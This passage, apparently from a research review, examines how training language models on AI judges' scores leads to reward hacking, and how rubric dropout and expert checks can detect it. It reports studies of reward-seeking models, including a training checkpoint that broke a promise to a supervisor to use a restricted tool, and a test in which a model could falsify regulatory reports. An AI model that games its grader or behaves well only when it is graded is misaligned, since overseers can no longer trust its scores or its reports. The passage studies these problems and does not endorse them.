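That experiment shows the weakness of a circular test, in which the same judge, or a similar one, provides both the training reward and the final evaluation. If the judge mistakenly scores an output too high during training, the same judge will repeat the mistake in the evaluation, and the whole gain will appear real.

A different judge helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. In the simple model above, if the two judges' errors have the same variance as quality and a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, an output that the training judge scores $z$ points above average will on average score

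$$z\,\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

points above average with the new judge. With independent errors, the new judge reports half of the gain, which is the true amount. With a correlation of 0.4, about what Kohli measured between judges from different model families, it reports 70%. A company could therefore change to another developer's judge, see most of its improvement confirmed, and still be overstating the real gain by 40%.

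Yang and colleagues warn in their survey of a longer-term version of this problem. If models and their evaluators keep adapting to each other, scores can go on rising while performance measured by independent criteria stagnates or declines.

A judge's grades can be checked against evidence that doesn't depend on similar models, such as a program's check of the facts, a patient's later outcome, or grades from experts who don't know which model wrote what. People can also check the evaluating judge on the trained models' own outputs. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used judges for both the rewards and the evaluation scores. To check the evaluating judge, three researchers rated how harmful 150 responses were without knowing the model, the training stage or the judge's score. The judge agreed with the average of two raters (alpha = 0.786) almost as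 well as the third rater did (0.807). It was more lenient than people on some kinds of response, so the team used its scores to track changes during training, not to measure absolute levels of harmfulness. A check like this has to include outputs from late in training, when a model has had the most opportunity to exploit its judge.

### Models that act on what they believe the grader rewards

A model can learn habits that exploit a judge without representing that a judge exists. It may also learn to infer what its grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect from behaviour, because a reward-seeking model and a model whose goal is to help the user act alike whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour.

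Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. The team trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents state that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

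$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader prefers } f) - R(\text{users prefer } f)$$

where $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$. If the first copy uses it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The conflict between grader and users is essential. In early trials with only one stated preference, models tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing.

The team applied this to several stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. Their preferences between the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

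The clearest result comes from a test of honesty in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't finish its task without it. A copy from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they stated that it rewarded honesty. For a copy from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. Before it saw any documents, the late copy had broken the promise nearly 90% of the time. The team's companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes the same pattern in a test where the model can falsify regulatory reports.

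Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known tendencies. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack had an average gap of 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the original. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

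These results don't describe the public version of o3, which had safety training. The grader in the documents was also an automated code grader, not a judge of medical or legal reasoning, and the trend was clearer on some tasks than on others. But if a model learns to work out what a judge rewards, it no longer has to find the judge's mistakes by chance. It may also behave well in a safety test only because it infers that a grader is rewarding good behaviour, and its score would be poor evidence of what it does when nobody is grading.

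### Stronger judges, and what their rubrics leave out

People who favour training on judges' scores reply that the worst results come from weak judges with fixed rubrics. They propose using stronger judges, changing the rubrics during training, and having the finished model checked by experts who played no part in the reward.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) tested the effect of a stronger judge. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric, and used either GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and weak, or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria the model had just begun to earn credit for and measured how often GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected that credit.

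With the weak judge, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but of the same kinds. For example, a judge may give full credit to an answer that meets only half of a criterion. If the criterion requires an answer to recommend stopping metformin because it builds up in the blood, an answer that recommends stopping it without giving the reason might pass.

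A better judge can't correct a rubric that rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare a model's answers from before and after medical training that used the strong judge. The three models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for accuracy and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

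The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, while only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. The metformin rubric, which has no penalty for the false claim about kidney damage, would also reward a model in training for listing as many explanations as it can. An automated system generated the rubrics in this study, but even in HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, 76.1% of the weight rewards including something.

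The judgments without a rubric also came from models, and no clinician confirmed that the trained model's answers were worse. However, all three judges agreed that they were, and the longer answers contained more incorrect claims. The stronger judge roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine and reduced it even more in science, so a better judge is worth paying for, although it doesn't solve the problem.

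### Changing the rubric during training

A model has more time to learn how to exploit a criterion that never changes. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore ignored a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. It graded all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores were still comparable. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 periodically graded the model on separate questions.

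When training used all the criteria, Claude's score for the medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Ignoring half the criteria reduced that fall to 16.4 points and raised the average score over the last third of training by 7 points in science and 2 in medicine.

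The method made much less difference to a model's peak score during training. The peaks were 31.2% and 31.5% in medicine, and 67.5% and 69.8% in science. A developer who stopped training at the right moment would therefore get most of the benefit without the method. But the training judge's score doesn't show when to stop, and using Claude for every grade would have cost twenty times as much.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that takes fewer resources to measure. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were without it. A shrinking difference means that the model is learning to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the leading models' highest score. The signal can show that a model has stopped learning from a rubric, but it doesn't measure the rubric's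 quality.

Developers can also write new criteria as the model changes. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that rubrics updated this way address only behaviour that has already appeared in training. Its method instead simulates how a model might exploit a rubric and repairs the rubric before training begins.

### Having experts check the result

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, measured how much experts add to rubrics. GPT-5.1 drafted rubrics for 7,034 medical questions and physicians revised them, at a total cost of about $15,000. On the hard part of HealthBench, a small Qwen model scored 5.2% before training, 21.2% after training on the drafts and 22.9% after training on the revised rubrics. The revisions mattered more on a separate test of medical reasoning, where the model scored 39.2% both before training and after training on the drafts, but 46.1% after training on the revised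 rubrics. All these results come from automated benchmarks. Training usually levelled off within 20 steps, which may have left little time for reward hacking.

In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model to recommend the next step in a hospital patient's care, and asked physicians to compare the results. A larger Qwen model wrote a rubric for each case and graded the answers. It could see what happened to the patient later, including what the care team did next, which gave it some independent evidence. But its grades were used both as the training reward and for the headline result, in which the new model scored 84.9% and GPT-5 scored 77.8%.

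Four physicians then compared answers without knowing which model had written them.

| New model compared with | Preferred by orthopaedic surgeons | Preferred by family doctors |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen model | 89.5% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 48.0% |

Both groups confirmed the improvement over the original model, but only the surgeons confirmed the lead over GPT-5. The new model's answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-5's. The surgeons valued thoroughness, while the family doctors wanted the answer first and fewer unnecessary tests. Rubric training accounts for only part of the improvement. It raised the score the judge gave the model from about 75% to 78%, and combining the trained model's weights with the original's raised it to 84.9%.

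The best evidence from science is *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), a Meta study that trained a model to write research plans. A frozen copy of the original model graded the plans with the extra help of rubrics that another model had extracted from published papers. In early experiments, training made the plans much longer, so the team set a strict length limit. In a 225-hour evaluation, machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original's for 70% of research goals and approved 84% of the rubric items. The team also reported relative gains of 12% to 22% on medical papers and new preprints, but only other models graded those plans.

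Training on rubrics can therefore produce improvements that experts recognise, even when the judge is no stronger than the model it trains. But in both studies with human graders, the experts compared finished models. In the *Rubric Dropout* runs, the trained models got worse while their reward was still rising. Experts would have to grade outputs from several stages of training to show whether their preference also peaks and then falls.
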